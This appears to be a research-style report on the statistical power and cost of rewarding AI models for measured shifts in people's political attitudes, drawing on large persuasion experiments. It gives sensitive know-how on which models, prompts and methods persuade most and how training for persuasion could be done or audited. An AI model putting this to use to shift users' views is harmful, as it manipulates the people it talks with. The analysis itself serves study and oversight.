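# Statistical power and cost of measured attitude change as a reward signal

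## What a reward built on attitude change consists of

In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, the system produces an answer, a scorer gives that answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the system so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. For large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer, a person who judges it, or a second model that has learned to predict the person's judgement. It could also come from a survey. People would say what they think of a policy, the system would argue with them, and they would then be asked again. The reward would depend on how far their answers moved.

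Researchers already measure attitude change routinely. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) notes that most persuasion studies rely on beliefs before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured attitude change in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

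### One respondent, start to finish

The supplement to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* describes the steps a respondent goes through in the first of those experiments. She signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and writes a few sentences so that a language model can check that she makes sense. A computer then picks one of ten political issues for her at random. She might get the statement that the UK should reach zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

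She answers three questions about it from 0 to 100: whether she opposes or supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. These answers are her pre-measure. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" item, so that 100 always stands for full agreement with the statement. If she answers 40, 62 and 42, the middle answer becomes 38 and her average is 40. (She is an invented respondent, and the plain average is an assumption.)

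She is randomly assigned to a condition only at this point. She has a 75% chance of talking to an AI instructed to persuade her and a 5% chance of reading a persuasive text. Otherwise she joins the control group, which receives no political persuasion. Most of its members also chat with an AI, but about topics such as dogs or office work. The model, its rhetorical style (one of eight), and whether it is given her first answers are also chosen at random.

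A conversation runs for two to ten turns. Persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes across the three experiments. The participant then answers the same three questions again. If her average is now 52, her recorded change is 12.

Twelve of what? Two units circulate in this literature, and they measure different things:

- Scale point: a group's average answer on the 0–100 scale rises from 50 to 54, which is 4 scale points.
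- Percentage point: the share of a group that supports the policy rises from 50% to 54%, which is 4 percentage points.

The same average change in attitude can occur whether everyone in a group crosses to the supporting side or nobody does. The average rises by 4 scale points if everyone moves from 20 to 24 or if everyone moves from 48 to 52, but people cross to the supporting side only in the second case.

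Published papers often blur this distinction. Hackenburg and colleagues give their results in "percentage points" although they measured them on the 0–100 scale, so their figures are scale points. Press coverage can accidentally add to the confusion. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes an American experiment in which a chatbot moved Trump supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost four points on a 100-point scale. Further down, a senior author of the research says that about one in 25 American respondents (4%) switched their voting intention. That 4% is a share of people, so it is a different finding from the four-point shift on the scale, despite the similar numbers.

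### Why one person's change is not the effect

The conversation may have moved this respondent by 12 scale points, but she might also have answered differently the second time because she had thought about the policy in the meantime or put the slider in a slightly different place. To measure the conversation's effect on her, a researcher would need to know how she would have answered at the same moment without it. That answer cannot be observed, because nobody can both have the conversation and not have it.

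Random assignment gets around the problem for groups, though not for individuals. If chance alone decides who hears the persuasive AI, any other differences between the two groups are due to luck, and the control group's average can stand in for the missing answers. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two averages at the end. Suppose both groups start at 48, the persuaded group ends at 58, and the control group ends at 50. The effect is 8 scale points, because the other 2 points of the persuaded group's 10-point change would have happened anyway. A chat about dogs is a sensible control because it takes similar time, involves the same kind of software, and comes between the same two rounds of questions.

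An average effect of 8 could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that half the group moved by 16 and the other half not at all. In the second case, the experiment would not show who had moved. The comparison also depends on the groups staying intact. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of the respondents in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments left after their assignment without giving a final answer, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers replaced the missing answers with the respondents' first answers, and the main results held.

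Even a clean comparison gives only an estimate, and three terms describe how good it is. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 scale points, about two thirds of them fall within 20 points of the average. The standard error measures how far the estimated effect would typically stray from the true effect if researchers repeated the study with fresh respondents. It shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many people. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

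EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide for people who run experiments, gives an example in which an effect of 5 points, a standard deviation of 20, and 500 people split evenly between treatment and control produce a power of 80%, the level that many disciplines treat as adequate. The standard error in that example is about 1.8 points (own arithmetic from EGAP's figures). With one person in each group it would be about 28 points, more than five times the effect, and anyone who estimates persuasion from a single pair of respondents faces roughly the same problem. Researchers can reduce the spread by adjusting for the pre-measure, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, because much of the difference between people existed before the conversation.

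Some papers report effects in standard deviations, which adds a third unit. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes/no policy question. On an attitude scale with an assumed standard deviation of 20, the same effect would be about 7 points. A reader who saw the 21 and the 7 in separate summaries could easily think they came from different experiments.

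### From a recorded change to a reward

An update is one change to a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual round of training. The model writes several answers to a question, a checking program scores each one 1 or 0, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like those that scored 1 more likely. The process then repeats with the next question.

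In a reward built on attitude change, a political issue replaces the question, a whole conversation replaces each answer, and a respondent replaces the checking program. The reward for a conversation is the respondent's final attitude minus the pre-measure, which is 12 in the example above.

A respondent can hear the case for net zero for the first time only once, so comparing eight conversations on equal terms requires eight people, whereas one program can grade eight answers to the same question. The difference between any two rewards therefore reflects differences between the people as well as between the conversations.

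A reward built on attitude change does not need a control group. If answers rise by 2 points whenever people are asked the same question twice, they rise by that much after every conversation, and comparing one conversation with another cancels the drift. Hackenburg and colleagues also left out the control group when they compared differently trained versions of a model. Without one, however, a trainer can't tell how much the system persuades in absolute terms. The reward could rise steadily without the trainer knowing whether the effect started at 8 points or at 0.

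Hackenburg and colleagues used two methods that resemble parts of this loop. In the first, they predicted each respondent's final attitude from the pre-measure and personal characteristics, kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended furthest above the prediction, and trained models to imitate those conversations. This treats one person's surplus change as a sign of a good conversation, with all the uncertainty just described. In the second, they built a reward model. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred, and then scores new answers without asking anyone (*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, 2026). Hackenburg and colleagues' model instead learned from 56,283 past conversations to predict the persuasive outcome. It then picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, which made some models more persuasive.

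Neither procedure sent a freshly updated model back to new respondents for the next reward. That step is the expensive one.

### Three jobs for the same survey

The same questions, put to the same kind of people, can serve purposes that differ enormously in how many people they take.

The cheapest test is whether a system persuades at all. It compares one system with a control group, so it has to detect the whole persuasion effect. On EGAP's assumptions, 500 respondents are enough to detect an effect of 5 points.

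Ranking two versions of a system is harder, because both may persuade and only the difference between them matters. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so if that difference is 1 point and the other assumptions stay the same, EGAP's 500 respondents become 12,500 (own arithmetic). Real differences are about this size. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 11.76 scale points for one release of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.51 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They could tell the two apart with some confidence, but each estimate required roughly 2,700 people, based on the number assigned to each model.

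Training needs many rewards. A run of 1,000 updates with 64 conversations each, figures assumed purely for illustration, would require 64,000 conversations with people, nearly as many as the respondents in all three of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments combined. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people across four experiments that set AI systems against debaters and professional canvassers. At 64 conversations per update, that dataset would cover fewer than 300 updates.

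Training does not need a ranking with 80% power at every update, which would take 12.5 million respondents (1,000 updates at 12,500 each). The 80% convention exists for people who want to publish a claim. A training procedure can take many small steps on poor information and still drift in the right direction, provided that the errors are not all on one side. The number of respondents it needs therefore depends on how much of each reward is signal.

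### The contrast with a unit test

Much recent progress in mathematics and programming has instead used rewards computed by a checking program. A unit test, for example, runs a piece of code on a known input and checks whether the output is correct. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest such reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, a checking program returns the same score every time, instantly and at almost no cost.

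An attitude reward has none of these properties. It takes nine minutes of someone's time before the closing questions begin, and a second person would give a different number. Its one advantage is that a 0–100 scale returns a number after every completed conversation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), checkable rewards are less noisy than human feedback but may be rare, because on a hard problem nearly every attempt can score 0, which leaves little to learn from.

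Surveying people is expensive, so it is appealing to replace them with language models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small language model to persuade another language model, which required no survey. However, language models may not change their minds as people do.

### What the price tells a forecaster

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train for. It is unclear how this rule applies to persuasion. On one view, persuasion is ideal for training because a developer need only ask people whether they have changed their minds, whereas checking that an explanation is correct may take an expert. On the other view, the answers are so noisy and slow to arrive that there are further expenses beyond asking. The disagreement is largely about how many respondents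 are needed, at what price, for how large an improvement.

Those numbers matter because training choices seem to affect persuasiveness more than model size does. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the three experiments, reports on two versions of one model that were released seven months apart and differed only in later training. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the researchers' statistics predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. If a direct human signal is affordable, rapid gains from optimizing for persuasion itself are a serious possibility. If not, gains have to come from cheaper substitutes or as a by-product of general ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, regards the by-product route as an open question, asking whether progress on tasks that a program can check will carry over to "fuzzy" ones such as persuasion.

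Because measuring attitude change is expensive, an auditor can also look for evidence that it was done. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* notes that experiments on people are the most realistic test of persuasion but are expensive and raise ethical difficulties. A developer who claims to have trained on live attitude change must have obtained tens of thousands of conversations. If the respondents were paid, there will be payment records and survey logs. A company that questioned its own chatbot users instead would have no recruitment costs, but would still need a record of which version of the model each user got and what they answered before and after.

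## How large an effect to expect

The number of respondents needed to measure a reward depends mostly on the size of the effect to be detected. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that effect, so a bad guess makes every later number wrong, including the price. There are now good measurements to start from, at least for conversations about British policy.

### Effects against a control group

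The largest body of evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 76,977 respondents in total, but some people took part more than once, and Prolific's account records show 42,357 different individuals. The first experiment compared 13 models on ten policy issues. The researchers chose issues with moderate public support so that answers could move in either direction. A second round of conversations, all with GPT-4o, covered a much wider range of topics. The second experiment tested training aimed at persuasion, and the third compared four leading commercial models: GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3, and two releases of GPT-4o.

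Both later experiments drew on 697 issue statements, from health care to defence, so their averages are unlikely to depend on one topic where attitudes are unusually easy to change. In the first and third experiments, some respondents read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI instead of talking with one.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people. They kept the three-item 0–100 scale and the non-political control chat. Respondents gave their view on one of ten British policy statements, and a website connected them to an AI or a live human without telling them which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

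In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion about candidates rather than policies. Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with an AI that argued for one side in a national election.

| Study | What respondents did | Sample | Outcome scale | Effect over control, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Read a 200-word message by GPT-4o | UK adults; 29,560 in the whole experiment | Three policy items, 0–100 | 6.1 |
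| Same | Read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | UK adults; 19,812 in the whole experiment | Same | 6.9 |
| Same | Talked with a leading commercial model | Same 19,812 | Same | 8.6 (GPT-4o, August 2024); 9.1 (Grok-3); 10.5 (GPT-4.5); 11.8 (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| Same | Talked with an AI under the most persuasive conditions | 500 selected conversations | Same | 15.9 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Talked with an AI that argued for a candidate | Voters in three countries | Candidate preference, 0–100 | About 2–3 (US); about 10 (Canada and Poland) |
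| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Talked with a human persuader | UK adults; 975 to 1,108 conversations per group | Three policy items, 0–100 | 4.7 (ordinary Prolific workers); 6.9 (canvassers); 7.2 (winners of a persuasion tournament); 8.3 (elite debaters) |
| Same | Talked with an AI that relied on facts and evidence | UK adults | Same | 13.9 |

It is sensible to assume that one conversation with a leading model about a policy will shift a British respondent's attitude by roughly 10 points. A short text from the same model has about two thirds of that effect (own arithmetic). In direct comparisons, conversation shifted attitudes more than the written message did, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5.

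The advantage of conversation over a written message may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from the first experiment again after a month, the effect of a GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the written message from 6.1 to 3.0. The gap had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.2, although the later estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.8. A reward computed minutes after the conversation would include the full initial gap.

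The maximum of 15.9 is the average effect in the 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive, rather than the effect of any one model or prompt. To choose them, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted attitude change from the AI model, its instructions, its training and its use of personal information. Each prediction came from data that excluded the conversation being predicted, which guards against picking conversations that had large effects by chance.

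The figure is believable. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 reached 15.5 points when instructed to rely on facts and evidence, averaged over versions with and without a reward model. Once a developer had a good model and a good prompt, other techniques seem to have added very little.

The increase from 11.8 points in 2025 to 13.9 in 2026 doesn't show that AI became more persuasive, because the experiments differed. Every AI in the later experiments had the facts-and-evidence instructions, whereas the 11.8 is an average over eight sets of instructions, some of them poor. With the facts-and-evidence instructions, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o had already reached 15.4. The issues also differed, and the later conversations were longer, with a median of 14 minutes against an earlier average of nine.

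Ordinary Prolific workers, typing live, moved respondents by 4.7 points. This is less than GPT-4o's 200-word message did in the earlier experiments, though those covered different issues. In the main analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved respondents 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. The difference was 6.0 points when they estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment.

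Lin and colleagues' American result, which includes the shift of almost four points in the AFP report, differs from the others. Most Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates, which probably left the AI with little to add. That would fit the earlier campaign research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. For estimating the cost of a reward built on an American presidential race, 2 or 3 points is a reasonable starting estimate. Detecting a 2.5-point effect takes 16 times as many respondents as detecting a 10-point effect (own calculation, assuming the same spread of answers).

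Political advertising provides an even lower benchmark. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomized experiments and stated the result in their title, *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed a large archive of campaigns' own tests and found that the differences between ads' effects were small but still worth finding.

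These two results are compatible. Suppose an average ad moves opinion by 1 point and a good one by 1.5 (invented figures). The half-point difference is tiny on the scale, but a campaign that finds the better ad gets 50% more persuasion from the same airtime. To find that ad, the campaign has to detect a half-point difference.

### One effect in three units

Scale points are the natural unit for a reward, but the same effect is often reported in standard deviations or percentage points. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the answers converts it to standard deviations. The regressions that Hackenburg and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of this standard deviation. In their second experiment, each extra point on the pre-measure was associated with 0.79 extra points on the final attitude. The standard errors imply that the standard deviation left after adjusting for the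 pre-measure (the residual standard deviation) is about 15 points. If answers were as widely spread before the conversation as after it, the full standard deviation is 15 divided by the square root of 1 − 0.79², or about 25 points (own arithmetic).

A 10-point effect is then 0.4 standard deviations. Dividing by the residual standard deviation instead gives 0.67 for the same effect, so it is worth checking which one a paper used.

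Expressing the effect in percentage points requires a further assumption, about how many people are close to the line between yes and no. Suppose that answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and that everyone above 50 on the scale would answer yes to a simple question about the policy. If half the respondents start above 50, a shift of 10 scale points raises the share who would answer yes from 50% to about 66%, a gain of about 16 percentage points. If only 10% start above 50, the same shift raises the share to about 19%, a gain of about 9 percentage points.

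Real answers don't follow a smooth bell curve. Kalla equated an effect of 0.36 standard deviations with 21 percentage points, but on a bell curve the same effect would be about 14 points from an even split. Both figures could be right, since people may cluster near the dividing line, and the yes/no question may not divide them exactly where the scale does. So a claim in percentage points is hard to compare with one in scale points without the question's wording and the starting split.

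### The smaller numbers that an optimizer has to detect

All of these effects compare persuasion with no persuasion. An optimizer has to detect differences between versions, and those that Hackenburg and colleagues measured are much smaller. The last two columns of the table below are this report's own calculations, which assume the bell curve just described, with a standard deviation of 25 and an even starting split.

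| What changed | Difference in scale points | Standard error | In standard deviations | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Best instructions instead of basic ones | 2.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4.5 | 1.26 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
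| Personalization instead of none | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

The 3.50 difference includes versions of both GPT-4o releases that used a reward model to choose their replies. Without those versions, the difference is 3.15. Outsiders don't know which of OpenAI's changes to the later training mattered.

The 2.29 figure for instructions averages models that responded quite differently. The best instructions told the model to lead with facts and evidence, while the basic ones told it only to be as persuasive as possible. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 was 5.0 points more persuasive with the facts-and-evidence instructions than with the other seven sets, but the older GPT-4o gained only 1.9 (own arithmetic). In the first round of the first experiment, a style modelled on parliamentary debate did slightly better than facts and evidence. A developer who found the best prompt for one model would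 have to test it again on the next model.

Forecasts based on computing power need particular care, because the pooled estimate of 1.59 extra points per tenfold increase depends heavily on the open models and may be a poor guide to the next commercial release. Among open models that the researchers gave identical conversational training, a tenfold increase was associated with 1.83 extra points. Among commercial models, the estimate was 0.32, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

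Personalization meant giving the model a respondent's initial answers and reasons, and in the later experiments also details such as age and party. It added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. The researchers could establish a gain that small only by pooling all their experiments. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting this gain takes nearly 400 times as many respondents as detecting the 8.5-point effect (own arithmetic).

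GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points in the second experiment (standard error 0.7) and 10.5 in the third (standard error 0.4). Chance alone can produce a gap of 0.9 points with standard errors this large, but someone who thought the scores came from two versions of a model might conclude that the developer had made it worse.

In a similar case from the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the human debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the respondent, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used about 54% more checkable facts. Their persuasion effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. More than 2,000 conversations, counting those before and after coaching, were too few to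 tell whether the coaching had worked.

Differences between individual persuaders were smaller still. The researchers estimated that people within the same group, such as the debaters or the Prolific workers, typically differed from their group's average by about 0.7 points. Some differences between versions are easier to detect. Limiting an AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length reduced its effect by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters.

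For planning, 3 points is a generous estimate of the difference between two versions of a system, 1 point is a reasonable one, and 0.4 points is what a refinement such as personalization might add. The reward model's gains fall within this range, at 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for commercial ones. These figures all describe finished changes to a system, and a single training update has a much smaller effect. If a run of 1,000 updates gained the whole 3.50 points between the two GPT-4o releases in equal steps, each update would add 0.0035 points (own arithmetic).

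## How many respondents one comparison takes

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of a chatbot persuades people more. Half of the respondents talk with one version and half with the other, and everyone answers the same attitude questions afterwards. A short formula gives the number of respondents needed.

### The formula

For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

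Here n is the number of respondents in one group, so the whole study takes twice as many. δ (delta) is the true version difference. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the final answers within a group, after any adjustment for the pre-measure.

The other numbers come from the standard error. Each group's average typically differs from its true value by σ ÷ √n. Because both averages have this error, the difference between them has a standard error of σ × √(2 ÷ n), which is where the 2 in the formula comes from.

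Researchers usually accept a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the two versions were equally persuasive, chance would produce a difference that large in only 5% of studies. But a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach that threshold only half the time, since an estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To reach it 80% of the time, the true difference, δ, has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives the formula, which simplifies to about 15.7σ² ÷ δ².

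As a check, the formula gives a total of 502 people (251 per group) for EGAP's example of a 5-point effect and a standard deviation of 20, compared with EGAP's figure of 500. The table below applies the formula to three values of σ, assuming equal groups, 80% power and a 5% significance level (own arithmetic).

| True difference (δ) | Respondents per group: 0–100 scale with a pre-measure (σ = 15) | 0–100 scale without one (σ = 28) | Yes/no question near an even split (σ = 50) |
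|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 120 | 390 |
| 5 | 140 | 490 | 1,570 |
| 3 | 390 | 1,370 | 4,360 |
| 2 | 880 | 3,070 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 3,500 | 12,300 | 39,200 |
| 0.5 | 14,100 | 49,200 | 156,800 |

Showing that a leading model persuades at all would take only 70 people in total if it shifts attitudes by 10 points. Detecting a 3-point gap between two versions takes about 800 people in total, and a 1-point gap about 7,000. A refinement worth 0.4 points, such as personalization, takes 22,000 people per group. Detecting the 0.0035 points that a single training update might add would take about 290 million people per group, far more than the population of the UK.

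The standard deviation of 28 is an assumption. The regressions in the previous section suggested about 25, which would lower the numbers in that column by a fifth. If people spread their answers evenly over the whole scale, the standard deviation would be 29.

The value of 50 comes from yes/no questions. If a share p of people say yes, the standard deviation is 100 × √(p × (1 − p)) percentage points, which is 50 at an even split and 30 when 10% say yes. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives figures close to those in this column, with about 80,000 survey responses needed in total for an effect of 1 percentage point and 3,200 for an effect of 5. The formula gives 78,400 and 3,140.

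That last column is in percentage points and the other two are in scale points, so reading straight across exaggerates the disadvantage of a yes/no question. If answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 and start evenly split, a shift of 3 scale points moves about 4.8% of people across the yes/no cutoff. Detecting that shift takes about 1,700 people per group with a yes/no question and about 1,090 with the scale and no pre-measure (own arithmetic).

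These figures assume the goal is to prove a difference. A developer who has to pick one of two versions anyway can take whichever scored higher. That choice is right 80% of the time if the true difference is only 0.84 standard errors, so the required sample is 11 times smaller. At a difference of 1 point and a σ of 15, that is about 320 people per group instead of 3,500 (own arithmetic). The developer would pick the worse version one time in five, but the mistake does little harm when the two differ by only a point.

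### Where the 15 comes from

A σ of about 15 can be calculated from Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement, though they do not report it themselves. In their second experiment, some respondents talked with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The researchers told the model to persuade with facts and evidence, and in one group they also told it to use made-up information. The added instruction made the model 0.73 points less persuasive, with a standard error of 0.51. About 3,600 people gave final answers, split almost evenly between the two groups. Rearranging the standard error formula gives σ = 0.51 ÷ √(2 ÷ 1,800), or about 15.3.

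The same calculation works for any comparison between two groups of similar size. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error. The last two columns of this table are this report's own calculations from the published standard errors.

| Comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues | People with final answers | Difference | Standard error | Implied σ | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
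| Facts plus fabrication or facts alone | 3,600 | −0.73 | 0.51 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| Reward model or none, commercial models, second experiment | 4,050 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| Reward model or none, commercial models, third experiment | 17,800 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 16.0 | 0.7 |
| Reward model or none, open models, second experiment | 19,300 | 2.32 | 0.22 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| March 2025 or August 2024 release of GPT-4o | 10,600 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 15.5 | 0.8 |
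| Personalization or none, open models, first experiment | 13,200 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 17.8 | 0.9 |

So a σ of 15 is slightly optimistic. At 16, every sample size in the first column of the earlier table grows by 14%. The last row is further from 15, probably because that round used only ten moderately popular issues. Commercial models in that round also give a σ of about 17, so the weakness of the open models can't fully explain the difference. A developer who trained on a few evenly contested issues might need 5,000 people per group to detect a 1-point difference, rather than 3,500.

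### A null result from a study that was too small

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether commercial AI models became more persuasive when a reward model picked the most promising of several candidate replies. They assigned 2,090 people to AI models that used the reward model and 2,108 to the same models without it. The estimated difference was −0.08 points (p = 0.864). If the reward model had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in 86% of such studies.

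Reward models seem to help commercial systems. In the third experiment, which assigned more than 9,000 people to each group, the reward model added 0.80 points, a gap that chance would very rarely produce.

The second experiment was too small to reliably detect the 0.80-point gain found later. Its minimum detectable effect was 1.4 points, and if the true gain was 0.80, an experiment of that size had about a 37% chance of detecting it. Its 95% interval ran from −1.05 to 0.88, which includes 0.80. The two estimates do not clearly contradict each other, since they differ by 0.88 points with a standard error of 0.55 (own arithmetic).

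There may also have been a real difference between the experiments. In the third, the reward model chose from 20 candidate replies at each turn instead of 12, and some of the commercial models were new. But the two results make sense without that explanation.

An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from "no significant difference" unless the standard error is reported with it. A developer that compared two versions on 300 people each and found no significant difference has ruled out very little, because a test of that size reliably detects only differences of about 3.4 points or more (own arithmetic, σ = 15).

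### Asking the question before the conversation

Most of the variation in final attitudes has nothing to do with the chatbot. Suppose one respondent starts at 15 and ends at 25, while another starts at 85 and ends at 91. Their final answers are 66 points apart, but they were already 70 points apart before the conversation. A researcher who sees only the final answers has to treat the whole 66-point gap as noise.

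With a pre-measure, the researcher can predict each person's final answer from the first one and compare only the prediction errors. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two answers, the variance (the standard deviation squared) of these errors is 1 − ρ² times the original variance. The required sample is proportional to the variance, so it also shrinks to 1 − ρ² times its original size.

The second experiment's correlation of 0.79 leaves 38% of the variance (1 − 0.79²). On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 410 people per group instead of 1,090 (own arithmetic). The reduction in sample size is 9% at a correlation of 0.3, 25% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.9.

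Other information about people is a poor substitute. Broockman and colleagues cite Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in which commercial scores and administrative records explained 0.5% of the variance in voters' stated vote choice. Adjusting for those data would reduce the required sample by the same 0.5%.

Using attitude change as the reward, meaning the final answer minus the first, is less efficient than the adjustment just described. If answers are equally spread before and after, the variance of the difference is 2 × (1 − ρ) times the original. At a correlation of 0.79, this is 42% of the original variance, compared with 38% for the adjustment, so a comparison takes about 12% more people. Below a correlation of 0.5, subtracting the first answer is worse than ignoring it, because it adds more noise than it removes (own arithmetic).

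### What asking twice does to the effect

For a long time, many political scientists avoided pre-measures. They worried that someone who had just answered 40 might stick to that number to be consistent, or might guess what the study was about and answer to please the researchers. Either would change the effect the study was meant to measure.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this by running experiments with and without a pre-measure and comparing the results. Across six studies, the designs gave much the same effects, and repeated questions made the estimates substantially more precise. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,000 people without a pre-measure but only 200 to 600 with one, depending on the correlation. (The formula gives nearly 800 for the design without a pre-measure, so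 the saving may be a little smaller than these figures suggest.)

Many researchers took up the advice, which rested on six experiments with students and online volunteers. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults. The respondents came from Prolific and Lucid, which supply paid volunteers, and from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits people at random. Each person took part in six short experiments. Two of these, chosen at random for each person, asked for an opinion once, and the other four asked twice.

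In three of the six experiments, different people saw different messages, as they would in a test of two chatbots. For example, some respondents learned that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget. In these between-groups experiments, a pre-measure reduced the standard error by a median of 41%. The correlation of 0.79 from the British data implies a similar reduction of 39% (own arithmetic).

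But effects were also about 20% smaller when people answered twice, across all 18 combinations of experiment and panel (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). For the between-groups experiments alone, the average was 21%. Most of the individual differences were too small to distinguish from chance, which may be why Clifford and colleagues did not see the pattern.

A smaller effect is harder to detect, so the shrinkage offsets part of the reduction in sample size. If the standard error falls by 41% and the effect stays the same, a study needs 35% of the original sample. If the effect also falls by 21%, it needs 56% (own arithmetic), which is still a worthwhile reduction for a few seconds of each respondent's time.

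Jordan and colleagues made the same point with a simulation. They assumed a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a pre-measure that halves the standard error but shrinks the effect by 20%. With about 400 respondents, the pre-measure raised power from 52% to 89%, and the average estimate was closer to the true effect despite the bias. With about 1,600 respondents, both designs had ample power and their errors were nearly equal. In a bigger study, the design without the pre-measure would estimate the size of the effect more accurately. Someone who only wants to know which of two versions is better can accept the bias, provided that it shrinks both effects in the same proportion.

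Hackenburg and colleagues measured all their effects in studies with a pre-measure. If asking respondents twice reduced these effects, the estimates already include the reduction, so a planner who uses them for δ should not subtract another 20%. The deduction is necessary only when δ comes from a study without a pre-measure.

Putting more material between the two questions seems to matter little. Jordan and colleagues varied the amount and found, contrary to their expectation, that more material made the effects very slightly smaller. This is reassuring for short surveys, but most of theirs took only five to ten minutes, so they can't show what happens when days pass between the questions.

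#### When the same person judges both versions

In the other three experiments, the same person responded to two versions of a question. This within-subject design removes even more noise, cutting the standard error by a median of 58%, but it also produced the one clear case of an enlarged effect. The researchers asked whether people would support a new methadone clinic either a quarter of a mile or two miles from their home. Among Prolific respondents, the extra distance raised support by 7.1 points on a 0–100 scale when each person saw one version, and by 12.6 points (77% more) when each person saw both.

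Perhaps seeing both distances drew attention to the distance, but that doesn't explain why the effect hardly changed on Lucid and was slightly smaller on AmeriSpeak. One odd result in 18 comparisons may be luck. The safer reading is that within-subject designs usually shrink effects a little but can occasionally inflate one.

A persuasion study can't copy this design exactly, because a respondent can hear an argument for the first time only once. She could still discuss one issue with the first version and a different issue with the second. This would control for how persuadable she is in general, but not for how she feels about each issue.

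#### An independent check on σ

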